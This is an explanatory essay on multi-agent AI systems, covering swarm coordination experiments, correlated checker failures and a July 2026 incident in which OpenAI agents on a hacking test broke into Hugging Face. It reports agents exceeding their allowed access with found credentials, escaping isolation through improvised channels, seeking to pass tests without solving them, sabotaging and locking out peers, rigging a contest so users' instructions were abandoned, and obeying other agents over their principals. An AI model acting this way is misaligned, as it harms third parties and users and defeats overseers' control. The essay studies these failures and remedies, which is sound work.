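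The models differed much more in how they combined their work. To change the main version of the game, an agent opened a pull request, a proposal that others could review and merge. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both closed few of them. The share they merged fell steeply as the swarms grew. Their pull requests often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The three newer models merged most of theirs.

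Anthropic also measured how much the agents worked on the same files. If an agent wrote a fraction $o_f$ of file $f$, its code-sharing score is

$$\frac{\sum_f o_f\,(1 - o_f)}{\sum_f o_f}.$$

On the measure of code sharing, an agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores 0.18, while an agent that wrote 10% of each of two files scores 0.9. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicts largely because the typical agent worked on files that other agents hardly edited. Only Sonnet 5 merged most of its work while also sharing more code, though sharing was low for every model. When a large share of work is merged, the agents may therefore be cooperating well, or they may hardly be touching each other's work.

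The chief executive's failure to help is weak evidence against orchestrators. Anthropic created the role with a prompt, whereas an orchestrator's harness can control when each agent starts and what it receives. The published merge rates also average the results from all three prompts, so they don't show whether the chief executive reduced conflicts.

Cursor had more success with a hierarchy of agents than with agents of equal status. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin says the equal agents in the first version avoided hard tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then had planners create tasks and workers carry them out without coordinating among themselves. Hundreds of workers could push changes to the same branch with few conflicts. This is the company's own account, and Lin gives no conflict counts for either version.

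### Three agents with incompatible instructions

In another experiment, Anthropic made cooperation harder by giving agents goals that could not all be met. Three copies of the same model each had to rewrite the same Python program, running on a shared server, in a different language. At first, none of them knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for four hours each time.

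Agents of every model soon assumed the others were obstructing them deliberately. They sabotaged each other's work and protected their own, sometimes disguising what they were doing. Anthropic sorted the runs into three kinds of settlement and a fourth group that never settled. In a settlement by force, one agent locked the others out. In a settlement by passivity, all but one gave up. In a truce, all three agents agreed on how to end the conflict, often by removing their sabotage and asking a human to decide.

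Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled, with dozens still unresolved after four hours. Runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. Mythos 5 did best, with a truce in 98% of its runs.

These runs were less peaceful than the 98% suggests. In some, a Mythos agent locked the others out and later reversed this, but Anthropic still counted the final truce. Anthropic concludes that the ability to cooperate doesn't simply rise with capability, because a more capable agent can also use force more quickly. If one of the shop's agents deleted the old database while the others were locked out, a later truce wouldn't restore the data.

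A truce could also leave users without the work they asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which language gave the fastest program. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust. The other two agents lost the contest and abandoned their users' instructions.

Anthropic says behaviour in real use inspired the experiment. But its researchers chose the contradictory tasks, and the agents had enough control over the server to lock one another out. The results therefore show what agents may do in such a conflict, but not how often one arises.

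### When the orchestrator writes the conflicting briefs

These three agents had no orchestrator, but an orchestrator could create the same conflict by accident. The shop's orchestrator might tell one subagent to keep all three programs on the new database and another to keep the old database complete until the check is finished. The second subagent sees that new orders have stopped reaching the old database and switches the website back. The first treats this as a fault and switches the website to the new database again. If they switch it every ten minutes, each database receives about ten orders at a time that the other lacks.

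Like Anthropic's agents, each of these subagents would know only its own instructions and have reason to see the other's work as an obstacle. The experiment didn't test subagents with a common orchestrator, so it is unknown whether they would sabotage each other's work.

An important advantage of a tree is that the orchestrator can withdraw one of the conflicting briefs. The shop's owner wants one outcome, so the contradiction is just a mistake. Anthropic's agents, by contrast, were acting on instructions that really conflicted, so at least two had to give way. But the orchestrator has to notice the problem first, and if it waits for both subagents to finish, it may learn of the conflict only after hours of switching.

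*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that orchestrators write overlapping briefs even when told to keep tasks apart. The manager in the study was told to give each coding agent a separate set of files. In the first round, 21.7% of tasks still overlapped with another task's files when there were up to four agents, and 35.1% did when there were up to eight. The researchers estimated these figures from the stated scope of each task, and two briefs can overlap without contradicting each other.

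The orchestrator could compare every pair of briefs before sending them, but $n$ briefs form $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, so ten briefs would require 45 comparisons. To make fewer comparisons, it could list the systems that each brief allows a subagent to change, and compare only briefs with a system in common. Each brief could also describe what the other subagents are changing and tell the subagent to report an unexpected change before reversing it.

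Many conflicts disappear if the orchestrator controls the order of work. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) presents a system in which the manager draws up a graph of dependencies and assigns a task only after the work it depends on has been merged into the main version. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier coding system, CodeR, that solved 22% of its problems with such a graph and 10% without it.

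A tree with several planners can still produce contradictions below the orchestrator. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that two planners in Cursor's later system would build the same idea in different places and in different ways when neither had information about the other's work. Planners that did have this information caused more trouble, because they blocked one another with competing edits. Cursor had the planners record decisions in shared design documents and had a neutral agent resolve conflicts during code merges.

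### Separate workspaces

Coding agents often work in separate Git worktrees, each with its own files, branch and index. If each agent had used its own worktree, the narrator's commit couldn't have picked up the other agents' deletions. With separate worktrees, conflicts appear when somebody merges the branches.

Two research teams disagree about whether this is worthwhile. Geng and Neubig tested it on PaperBench, where agents write the code for published research papers, and on Commit0-Lite, where they fill in missing parts of Python libraries. Liu and colleagues repeated the Commit0-Lite test with a newer model and also tested their own method, in which agents share one workspace and software checks every write. The scores are percentages.

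| Test | One agent | Shared workspace, separated by instructions | Separate worktrees | Shared workspace with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geng and Neubig, PaperBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.2 | 55.5 | 63.3 | not tested |
| Geng and Neubig, Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 59.1 | not tested |
| Liu and colleagues, Commit0-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.4 | 65.4 | 63.8 | 82.5 |

Each team found that its preferred method did best, so neither result shows which method is better. Liu and colleagues offer a plausible reason for the difference. On libraries whose parts depended heavily on one another, worktrees scored 36.3%, compared with 59.5% for one agent and 70.9% for the checked workspace. Agents in separate worktrees can't see each other's decisions, so much of their work may rest on incompatible choices by the time they merge it.

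Worktrees also saved no time in Geng and Neubig's main tests. On Commit0-Lite, the team with Sonnet 4.5 took 1,583 seconds, compared with 693 for the single agent, and cost about four times as much. The agents worked in parallel, but the manager merged and tested their branches one at a time. Teams of eight agents scored lower than teams of four.

The checked workspace accepts an agent's write only if, for every file $g$ that the agent has read,

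$$v_g^{\text{read}} = v_g^{\text{now}},$$

where $v_g$ is the file's version number. If any file has changed, the software rejects the write and sends the agent the current content. This catches stale reads as well as lost updates, provided it tracks everything the agent relied on. In the cluster case, it would have stopped agent A's repair only if it had treated the list of services as something A had read. It also cost more than four times as much as one agent with Sonnet 4.6. With two other models, one agent had the higher average score per library, though the checked team passed more tests in total.

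Separate workspaces protect the subagents' scripts but not the shop's orders. Lyu and colleagues point out that nobody can simply fork a production database and merge the copies later. The shop could make a test copy, but customers would keep placing orders in the original.

### Locks and single owners

A lock works well when a program holds it for milliseconds, but an agent may hold it for minutes while reasoning. At Cursor, agents held locks too long or failed to release them, and some updated the shared file without taking the lock. Even when the locks worked, 20 agents achieved about as much as two or three.

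Lyu and colleagues compared locks with other methods on ten pairs of tasks they designed to conflict. The table shows the average speed and the result of the case with the bad trial copy.

| Method | Average speed, compared with taking turns | Time in the trial-copy case | Correct result in that case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take turns | 1.0 | 50.2 seconds | Yes |
| No coordination | about 1.5 | 31.8 seconds | No |
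| Locks | 1.04 | 53.1 seconds | Yes |
| Restart after a conflict | 0.93 | 63.7 seconds | Yes |
| Notify the agent, which repairs its work | 1.4 | 32.8 seconds | Yes |

Without coordination, only 13% of runs ended correctly, but the tasks were chosen because they conflict, so this isn't an estimate for agents in general. Locks caused an average of 0.81 deadlocks per run, because agents read widely at the start and then needed to change things that others had locked for reading. Restarting agents after a conflict used 1.83 times as many tokens as having them take turns, because each conflict discarded minutes of reasoning.

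The last method, Lyu and colleagues' own, tells an agent when something it has read changes, and the agent decides which parts of its work to redo. In 5 of 100 runs, the agent misjudged whether the change mattered. The software also has to be able to reverse most actions. It holds back irreversible ones, such as payments, until the agents ahead in the agreed order have finished. The experiment used two peer agents at a time, so its results may not hold for a large tree of agents.

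Giving each resource a single owner is simpler. For example, only the redirecting subagent could have permission to change the connection settings, and any other subagent would have to request changes. This prevents lost updates to the settings but not stale reads. In the cluster case, the two agents never changed the same object, yet B still copied a version that A was about to replace.

An owner can also become a bottleneck. If a fraction $s$ of the work has to go through one agent, $n$ agents can work at most

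$$\frac{1}{s + (1-s)/n}$$

times as fast as one. With $s = 0.2$, ten agents are at most 3.6 times as fast, and no number of agents can be more than five times as fast. By the same formula, Cursor's 20 agents with locks performed as if 30% to 47% of their work had to happen one agent at a time. Cursor later tried an agent that integrated everyone's changes and removed it because it created more bottlenecks than it solved.

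The shop gains little by having subagents redirect programs and copy orders at the same time. Its orchestrator can have several subagents copy separate batches of old orders in parallel, and withhold permission to change the connection settings until they finish. The orchestrator doesn't control customers, who will keep ordering, so the owner may have to close the shop for a few minutes while a program copies the last orders and the redirecting subagent switches the website over.

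## Subagents built on the same model that fail together

Subagents can fail together even when each has its own workspace and none reads another's messages. Suppose the mistake of treating status code 9 as test orders, when it marks refunds, now comes from an outdated note in the shop's old database. The orchestrator starts three subagents to check the copy, each with a fresh context. All three read the note, leave out the orders with code 9, and report that the copy is complete.

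This is a common-cause failure, in which several agents fail together because they share a model, a brief or an environment. In contagion, one agent persuades another to adopt its error or aim. The difference is whether the second agent would have failed without seeing anything from the first. Each of the three checkers would have failed on its own. If only one of them had read the note and then convinced the other two, that would have been contagion.

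Anderson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation. The essay describes two ways that misaligned behaviour (behaviour that an AI's developers and users don't want) can spread. In agent-agent spread, an idea or behaviour passes from one agent to another, as when agents in the Hugging Face attack cited their peers' actions as a reason to continue. In environment-agent spread, many agents encounter the same thing, such as text in a company's code repository, and each reacts to it the same way. Anderson warns that a single event could affect every agent that works there, though he describes this second route only as a possibility.

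The two need different remedies. Stopping the checkers from talking to one another would prevent contagion, but all three would still read the note. It would also stop a checker that saw through the note from warning the others.

### The arithmetic of three checkers

Suppose each of three checking subagents misses a given fault 10% of the time. If their misses are independent, all three miss it with probability $0.1^3$, or 0.1%.

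Now suppose half of each checker's misses come from a shared cause. With probability $c = 0.05$ the shared cause is present and all three miss the fault. Otherwise each misses it independently with probability $q$, which has to be about 0.053 for each checker's total to stay at 10%. The chance that all three miss the fault is then

$$c + (1-c)\,q^3 = 0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.053^3 \approx 0.05.$$

That is 5%, fifty times the first figure. Nearly all of it comes from the shared cause, so ten checkers would do barely better than three. Testing the checkers one at a time wouldn't reveal the problem, because each misses 10% of faults whether or not the misses share a cause.

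Real blind spots are probably less clear-cut, with some faults that a model nearly always catches and others that it usually misses. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out what this does to a series of checks when the harness accepts an answer only if every check passes it. Let $p$ be the share of answers that are right at the start, and $\alpha$ the chance that a particular wrong answer passes one check. After $k$ checks, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

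$$\frac{(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}{p + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[\alpha^k]}.$$

In Han's example, half the answers start out wrong. A check passes 30% of wrong answers on average and never rejects a right one. The results of two checks of the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

| Number of checks | Accepted answers that are wrong, if checks are independent | The same, if checks are correlated |
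|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 8.7% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

The first check removes most of the easy errors, so most of the errors left for later checks are ones this kind of checker tends to accept. If the checker always accepts some errors, no number of checks will remove them. Extra checks can even do harm when the checker also rejects some right answers, because they may remove right answers faster than the remaining wrong ones. Han's figures come from a mathematical model and simulated data, so they show how large the effect could be but don't measure it in real checkers.

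### When an orchestrator uses copies of itself as reviewers

An orchestrator can easily start another agent on its own model to review a plan. The reviewer has a fresh context, so it may notice an instruction the orchestrator has lost. Han cites a 2025 result by Tsui in which 14 open models missed an average of 64.5% of their own errors, but caught the same errors when they appeared to come from elsewhere. A reviewing subagent sees the plan as someone else's work, which should help with errors of this kind. The review is less likely to help if the plan rests on something the model generally gets wrong.

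*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) measured how often two agents fail together. The researchers ran 18,000 short retail and finance jobs, such as applying a refund policy, in which one agent handed work to another. A program scored each agent separately. The first agent always ran on the same small Mistral model, while they varied the second agent's model.

| Second agent's model | Jobs in which both agents failed | Share of jobs with any failure in which both failed |
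|---|---|---|
| The same model | 36.3% | 90.0% |
| A smaller model from the same company | 38.2% | 73.6% |
| A model from another company | 33.1% | 79.5% |

If two copies of one model had failed independently, both would have failed in only 14.6% of jobs. With the smaller model as the reviewer, both agents failed on the same job slightly more often than with two copies, so using a different model as the reviewer doesn't necessarily help. The last column looks better for the smaller model mostly because that model failed more often by itself.

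In a handoff, the first agent's mistake can cause the second's. The researchers therefore also ran jobs in which three workers never saw one another's output. When two of these workers shared a model, both failed in 83% of the jobs in which at least one did. When their models came from different companies, the figure was about 64%. Some jobs are hard for any model, which would explain much of the 64%, so the 19-point gap is a better guide than the 83% to what sharing a model adds. These small models failed more than a third of the time and ran at a setting that gives little variation between attempts, so the gap could be different for stronger models. The scores also record whether each agent did its own task correctly, which isn't quite the same as whether a reviewer would catch a fault.

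A strong orchestrator that reviews cheaper subagents has a related problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to grade other models' answers. Each grader overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake.

### Identical agents make similar choices

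Agents' tendency to make the same choices flooded the job queue in Anthropic's experiment, and it also shows up in smaller decisions. When 30 agents started together in an early version of the game-building experiment, 18 created a branch named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Anthropic also told a swarm to work together while each agent built something impressive. More than half chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. The agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could have warned one another.

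A shared branch name is easy to fix. But if five subagents copying records all put them in a temporary table called "orders_copy", they may overwrite one another's work. The orchestrator can prevent this by giving each subagent a different table name.

Anthropic expects agents outside its experiments to vary more, because they will have different histories and often different models. Subagents in one tree may vary less than that, because the same orchestrator writes all their briefs at about the same time.

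### One lying source, or one agent with the deciding fact

When one subagent disagrees with most of the others, the orchestrator has to decide how to respond. Anthropic ran two experiments in which opposite decisions turned out to be right.

In the first, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. It depended on reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports partly overlapped, so a false one would eventually contradict an honest one, but nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still made about 85% of its route decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Because the scouts were scripted, the experiment measured the agent's judgment, not how a real subagent would lie.

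In the second experiment, groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates or two properties. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, while individual agents held the facts that should have decided the choice in favour of the better one. The agents discussed the options and then voted. Across 400 episodes per model, a majority chose the better option in about 85% of episodes with Mythos 5 and in 17% to 36% with the other models. A coin toss would have been right half the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups' problem was communicating the facts, not understanding them.

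More trust would help in the second experiment, because the group would give more weight to a fact that only one member reports. In the first, it would make the agent more likely to believe the liar. Less trust has the reverse effect, so a general instruction to be more trusting or more sceptical fixes one failure but worsens the other. Anthropic points out that human institutions make trust depend on circumstances. A court, for example, gives less weight to a witness with something to gain but still protects a lone witness.

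Suppose four of the shop's subagents report that the copy is complete and a fifth reports missing refunds. The orchestrator can look up the orders that the fifth subagent names, but it can't settle the disagreement by counting reports. The lookup takes a few seconds and a wrong deletion is permanent, so one specific objection should be enough to delay the deletion but not to cancel the job. Otherwise, a single confused subagent could block the work indefinitely.

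### Monoculture collapse and conformity bias

In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2025 guide from Australia's Gradient Institute, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues give names to two ways a group of agents can reach a false consensus.

In monoculture collapse, agents that run on the same or similar models share biases and limitations, so they fail on the same inputs. The guide describes a hypothetical bank with five fraud-detection agents derived from one model. The agents have different jobs, such as monitoring transactions, scoring risks and checking compliance, but all five misread the wording used in a new fraud. The system reports high confidence because all its agents agree. This is a common-cause failure, which can happen without any communication between the agents.

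Conformity bias arises when agents interact. One agent makes a mistaken claim, others accept and repeat it, and their agreement puts more pressure on the rest. The group can end up confident about a claim that no member was sure of at the start. Reid and colleagues say that instructions to reach agreement, a confident and well-argued early claim, or votes that other agents can see can all cause this. They connect it with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with whoever they are talking to. Conformity bias is more likely when no agent is assigned to challenge the others.

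An orchestrator can produce the same bias by stating the answer it expects. It might write in a brief, "The copy went well and we expect no missing orders. Please confirm." A subagent that finds 40 unmatched orders may then dismiss them as test data. If three subagents receive this brief, each may defer to the orchestrator. The orchestrator then gets three confirmations of its own guess, which seem independent because no subagent saw the others' reports. In a neutral brief, the orchestrator would ask for the number of unmatched orders and a list of them.

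Before relying on its checkers, the shop could measure the effect by removing 20 orders from a test copy, sending half the checkers the leading brief and half the neutral one, and comparing how many missing orders each group reports. It could also compare which orders each checker misses to find shared blind spots. Reid and colleagues suggest similar tests, such as showing an agent invented answers from its peers and recording how often it abandons a correct answer. They caution that agents may behave differently in real use, where the pressure to agree is less obvious.

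### Does mixing models help?

Anderson recommends always monitoring a group of agents with a different model from the one they run on, ideally one from another developer's line of models. The evidence supports this, but the gain is smaller than you would expect from the number of models.

Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the best model from each company may not give independent checks. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, so even unrelated models would be expected to agree more than 33% of the time, but a wrong answer that misleads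 every model is itself a common cause of failure.

A simple formula converts correlation into a number of independent votes. If $n$ models have an average correlation $\bar{\rho}$ between their errors, they are worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,\bar{\rho}}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows or contradicts. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

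All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The test counted the majority view of 100 people as correct, and many items were open to dispute, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. A database comparison has clearer answers, and the models' errors could be more or less correlated there.

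*SynthAVE* (2026) directly compares models within and across families on checking product data for online shops. The correlation between errors was 0.53 for judges from the same family and 0.34 for judges from different families. By the formula, three judges from one family are worth about 1.5 independent votes, and three from different families are worth about 1.8. Mixing families is a real improvement for little effort, but three judges are still worth far fewer than three independent votes.

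Company names are also only a rough guide to which models will fail differently. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that using a different model consistently weakened the link between two agents' failures, but choosing one from a different company as well had no reliable further effect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compared 38 models by how much of their writing a compression program could treat as repeated patterns. The pairs with the least in common on this measure had about half as many shared errors as the pairs with the most, after allowing for chance. The overall relationship was modest, and differences in the meaning of the models' answers barely predicted shared errors at all. A team with only a few candidate models would learn more by testing them all on the same planted faults.

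Accuracy also depends on how the orchestrator combines the answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the test questions correctly, while the best single model answered 90.5% correctly. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but a vote can reject a right answer if only one model gives it. The best judge in Kohli's tests also did about as well as the panel or better, although the panel in *SynthAVE* beat each of its members.

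This is a reason for the shop to look at the records whenever checkers disagree, instead of taking a vote. Doing so takes more time when a checker raises a false alarm, and it doesn't help when every checker is wrong, as happened on 1.6% of the legal questions and 5.1% of Kohli's items.

### Different tasks and different evidence

Checkers can also differ in what they look for. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (2025) describes four agents that each search a program for different kinds of bug. The correlation between them was only 0.05 to 0.25. A single agent scored 32.8% on average, and the four together scored 39.7 percentage points more. Much of this is because the agents were looking for different bugs. Together they find more kinds of bug, but if only one of them looks for security holes, the others won't make up for its mistakes.

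Using different models or assigning different tasks wouldn't necessarily protect the shop from the outdated note, because every checker that relies on the old database might accept it. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes rechecking a source from consulting an independent one. It cites a proof by Bara that a program that has only the reports can't distinguish independent confirmations from several reports that all go back to one source. The shop's orchestrator has the same limitation unless each report lists the records and notes the subagent used.

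The shop's payment provider has its own list of customers' payments, which doesn't use the shop's status codes. A subagent could try to match each payment to an order in the new database. It would find payments with no order, including those from the customers waiting for refunds, even if it ran on the same model as the three checkers that relied on the note.

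## Agents that take orders from other agents: the Hugging Face attack of July 2026

Suppose the subagent that matches payments to orders reports that refunds are missing. The deleting subagent then receives a message: "Discrepancy known and approved. Delete the old database now." The shop's orchestrator may have sent this after asking the owner or after misreading the report, or another agent may have left it in a file the subagents share. The deleting subagent sees the same words in all three cases.

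A subagent is useful only if it follows its briefs. If it questioned all of them, the orchestrator would gain little by delegating. But a subagent usually sees too little of the job to judge whether an order makes sense, so a small enough piece of a crime can look like routine work. Anderson mentions a hacking group that took advantage of this by splitting a cyber campaign among subagents to get past a model's safeguards.

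The deleting subagent needs to know who sent the order and whether the sender had the right to give it. The harness can show that a message came from the orchestrator by delivering the orchestrator's messages through a channel that no other agent can write to. But the orchestrator can still give an order it has no right to give. If the owner said to delete nothing until every record matches, an earlier order to delete is unauthorized even when it comes from the orchestrator.

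Checking also has a cost. Let $f$ be the fraction of orders that are wrong or unauthorized, $L$ the average loss from obeying one of them, and $c$ the cost of a check that would catch it. Obeying without a check is cheaper on average when

$$fL < c.$$

If one deletion order in 1,000 is wrong and a wrong deletion costs the shop $50,000, the expected loss is $50 per order, so it is worth calling the owner to check. An order to count the rows in a table can do almost no damage, so checking it would waste time.

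### How training might teach deference

Developers can train subagents by having an orchestrator send them briefs and rewarding them for finishing the job. If every brief in training is legitimate ($f = 0$), a subagent that obeys at once never does worse than one that checks the brief first. The subagent might learn to follow the orchestrator its user appointed, or it might learn to do what other agents ask. Both habits earn the same reward in training because they differ only when an agent with no authority gives an order, which first happens after training.

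This mechanism is plausible but unproven. The best-documented relevant case is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI agents that were supposed to work alone on a hacking test found a way to communicate, gave one another work, and broke into Hugging Face's systems.

OpenAI confirms in its technical report on the attack that it trains its most advanced models to work with other agents. A model with a particular collaboration tool can launch a small number of subagents, delegate work to them and exchange information with them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a shorter account, adds that agents are supposed to stay isolated in most training and evaluation settings. The company believes that unauthorized communication began as a generalization from the multi-agent training.

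The first known note dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run was missing a file and left a request for other agents to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. According to OpenAI, training then reinforced the use of improvised channels. In a run that contributed to the main model in the attack, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

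All this concerns how agents communicate. On whether they obey each other, OpenAI says only that agents "did not consistently distrust goals passed along by other agents", and it doesn't attribute this to multi-agent training. Wijk and colleagues, the outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, raise that possibility. One researcher pointed out to them that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took other agents' requests as instructions. The investigators did not look into this because it was outside their agreed scope.

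The only evidence linking subagent training to communication is OpenAI's review of its own models' reasoning, and the only evidence linking it to obedience is one remark. A proper test would be to train two versions of a model, one with multi-agent tasks and one without, and give both unauthorized orders. Wijk and colleagues also note reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, so the cause is probably not unique to OpenAI's methods. It could still be multi-agent training, because other developers also train their models to delegate.

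OpenAI is now building training environments that teach its models to distrust unauthorized instructions. In effect, this raises $f$ above zero during training. The environments will also need plenty of authorized instructions, or the models could learn to delay every job by asking questions.

### A hierarchy that nobody appointed

The hacking test, ExploitGym, requires an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data as proof. In early July, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on it. About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol.

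Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's creators estimate that the specified flaw cannot be used to break in on 30% to 40% of them, and OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of its models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so they were more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as tasks that some model had solved.

The agents got past the barriers around them by exploiting weaknesses in software they shared and, later, in other companies' systems. On the evening of July 8, one agent decided that its task was impossible and left a message asking for ideas. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages in the same place. "We've found other agents!" one of them reasoned. According to Wijk and colleagues' reconstruction, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by the end of July 13.

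The hierarchy began about ten hours after the first message, when an agent with the same task as the founder, but a much larger computing budget, asked for the founder's notes. The founder sent them, reasoning that the newcomer "can take over research". Most of that research was about how to get a passing score without solving the task. The newcomer saw that many agents were duplicating one another's work and began to hand out assignments, eventually hundreds of them.

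While it was active, this coordinator sent about 10% of all assignments on the board. Its share fell from around 20% on July 9 to about 5% on July 11, as other agents took on similar roles. The agents that accepted its assignments often passed parts of the work to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, 9 had received work that originated with the coordinator. With a sample this small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

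The 30% looks like the result of long chains of command, but it need not be. If the coordinator sent 10% of all assignments, an agent that received three assignments from senders chosen at random would have a

$$1 - 0.9^3 \approx 27\%$$

chance of getting at least one from the coordinator directly. Longer chains did exist. In one project the coordinator named a series of owners, who searched for volunteers, and a dozen or more agents offered help to the volunteer they finally found.

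Most of the agents' messages resembled forum posts, which suggests a looser organization than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). Excluding files, about 53% of the messages that the investigators could classify shared information or ideas, 27% were questions or requests, and only about 5% were explicit coordination, such as claiming a task, assigning one or asking others to wait. These shares are approximate because the investigators sorted messages by simple text patterns, and some of the requests were effectively orders.

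### Recruiters, holds and quarrels

Some of the agents' experiments could end an agent's run or ruin its chance of completing its own task. The coordinator often assigned a long-running agent as a recruiter, which looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to take the risk.

One recruit had promised to run such an experiment. It had reasoned, "Coordinator assumes sacrificial. We should obey collective." Later it tried to delay the experiment by two hours. Another agent urged it to keep its promise, arguing that the recruit had already lost any chance of a score and that the result would "save hundreds". The recruit seems to have given in, although the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

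The recruit also reckoned that it had little to lose, so it may not have acted purely out of obedience. Another agent still had a very large budget and hesitated to give it up, but then concluded that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that the sacrifice was rational. Both agents listened to their peers and made their own calculations, and the transcripts don't show which determined their decisions.

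The agents also developed rules for sharing things. An agent could post HOLD to make others wait, VETO to block a proposal, or STOP to halt an action, and it could declare itself the owner of a shared item. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was silent. A teammate had a copy, but restoring it risked breaking the rule that only the owner could write to the file. The teammate looked up how other agents had handled a similar case, announced a countdown to give others time to veto, and then restored the file. When the owner came back, it thanked the teammate and took over again.

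The rules often failed. One agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to veto a riskier proposal, and went ahead when nobody answered in time. Another issued a HOLD and then found that a different agent had overwritten its work anyway. OpenAI quotes a complaint on the board about agents that kept blocking a shared queue and "ignored our pause requests".

A more worrying failure occurred when agents did follow the rules. One agent had obtained credentials for a cloud service. In the investigators' paraphrase, it reasoned that there were no HOLDs and that the board did not prohibit using the credentials outside Hugging Face, so it was free to see what they gave access to. It treated the other agents' silence as permission, which they had no right to grant.

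On July 13 an agent accidentally posted under another's name and set off an action nobody wanted. The agents responded by signing messages cryptographically. At least 19 of them published keys that day, and they sent 429 signed messages. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key wrote the message. These signatures could not show that the sender had authority to give orders, because nothing connected the keys to OpenAI or to anyone else entitled to give them. At least one agent acted on a signed message, apparently without verifying the signature.

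### How the attack grew and faded

The attack on Hugging Face was one of several projects until July 11. An agent had found working credentials the day before, and when another break-in method succeeded, hundreds of agents left their other work to join the attack. About 700 took part in all, including more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. According to OpenAI, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

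The coordinator of the earlier projects sent some assignments connected with the attack but did not lead it. Other agents divided the work into "lanes" and assigned agents to them.

Assignments explain only some of the participation. Wijk and colleagues had analysis agents look for the reasons given by 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason that agents gave for joining | Agents out of 100 |
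|---|---|
| Information about how the test was scored, or access to the scoring program | 97 |
| A solution to their task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or the division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

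The investigators had no time to inspect these labels closely, and an agent may follow an order without mentioning it. Even so, almost all of the agents expected to gain something for their own tasks, and an agent can join a project for that reason without being deferential. Deference probably mattered more after agents joined, when they waited for permission or took on the part of the work that another agent gave them.

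At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, a large fraction of the agents stopped at once. Activity on the board then dropped sharply. All 11 agents that the analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped by early that day. The investigators suspect that an outside process killed the runs, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13.

The drop had at least two causes besides the hierarchy's loss of its leaders. Many ordinary agents stopped at the same time, and the attack had found little that helped with the tasks. The remaining agents found new leadership quickly. On July 13 another agent was coordinating a renewed intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI reports that agents kept attacking those systems until July 19. Agents had also recovered quickly from an earlier interruption. When OpenAI rebuilt the shared software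 on July 6, it happened to erase a previous board, and agents had a new one two days later.

### When agents doubted an order

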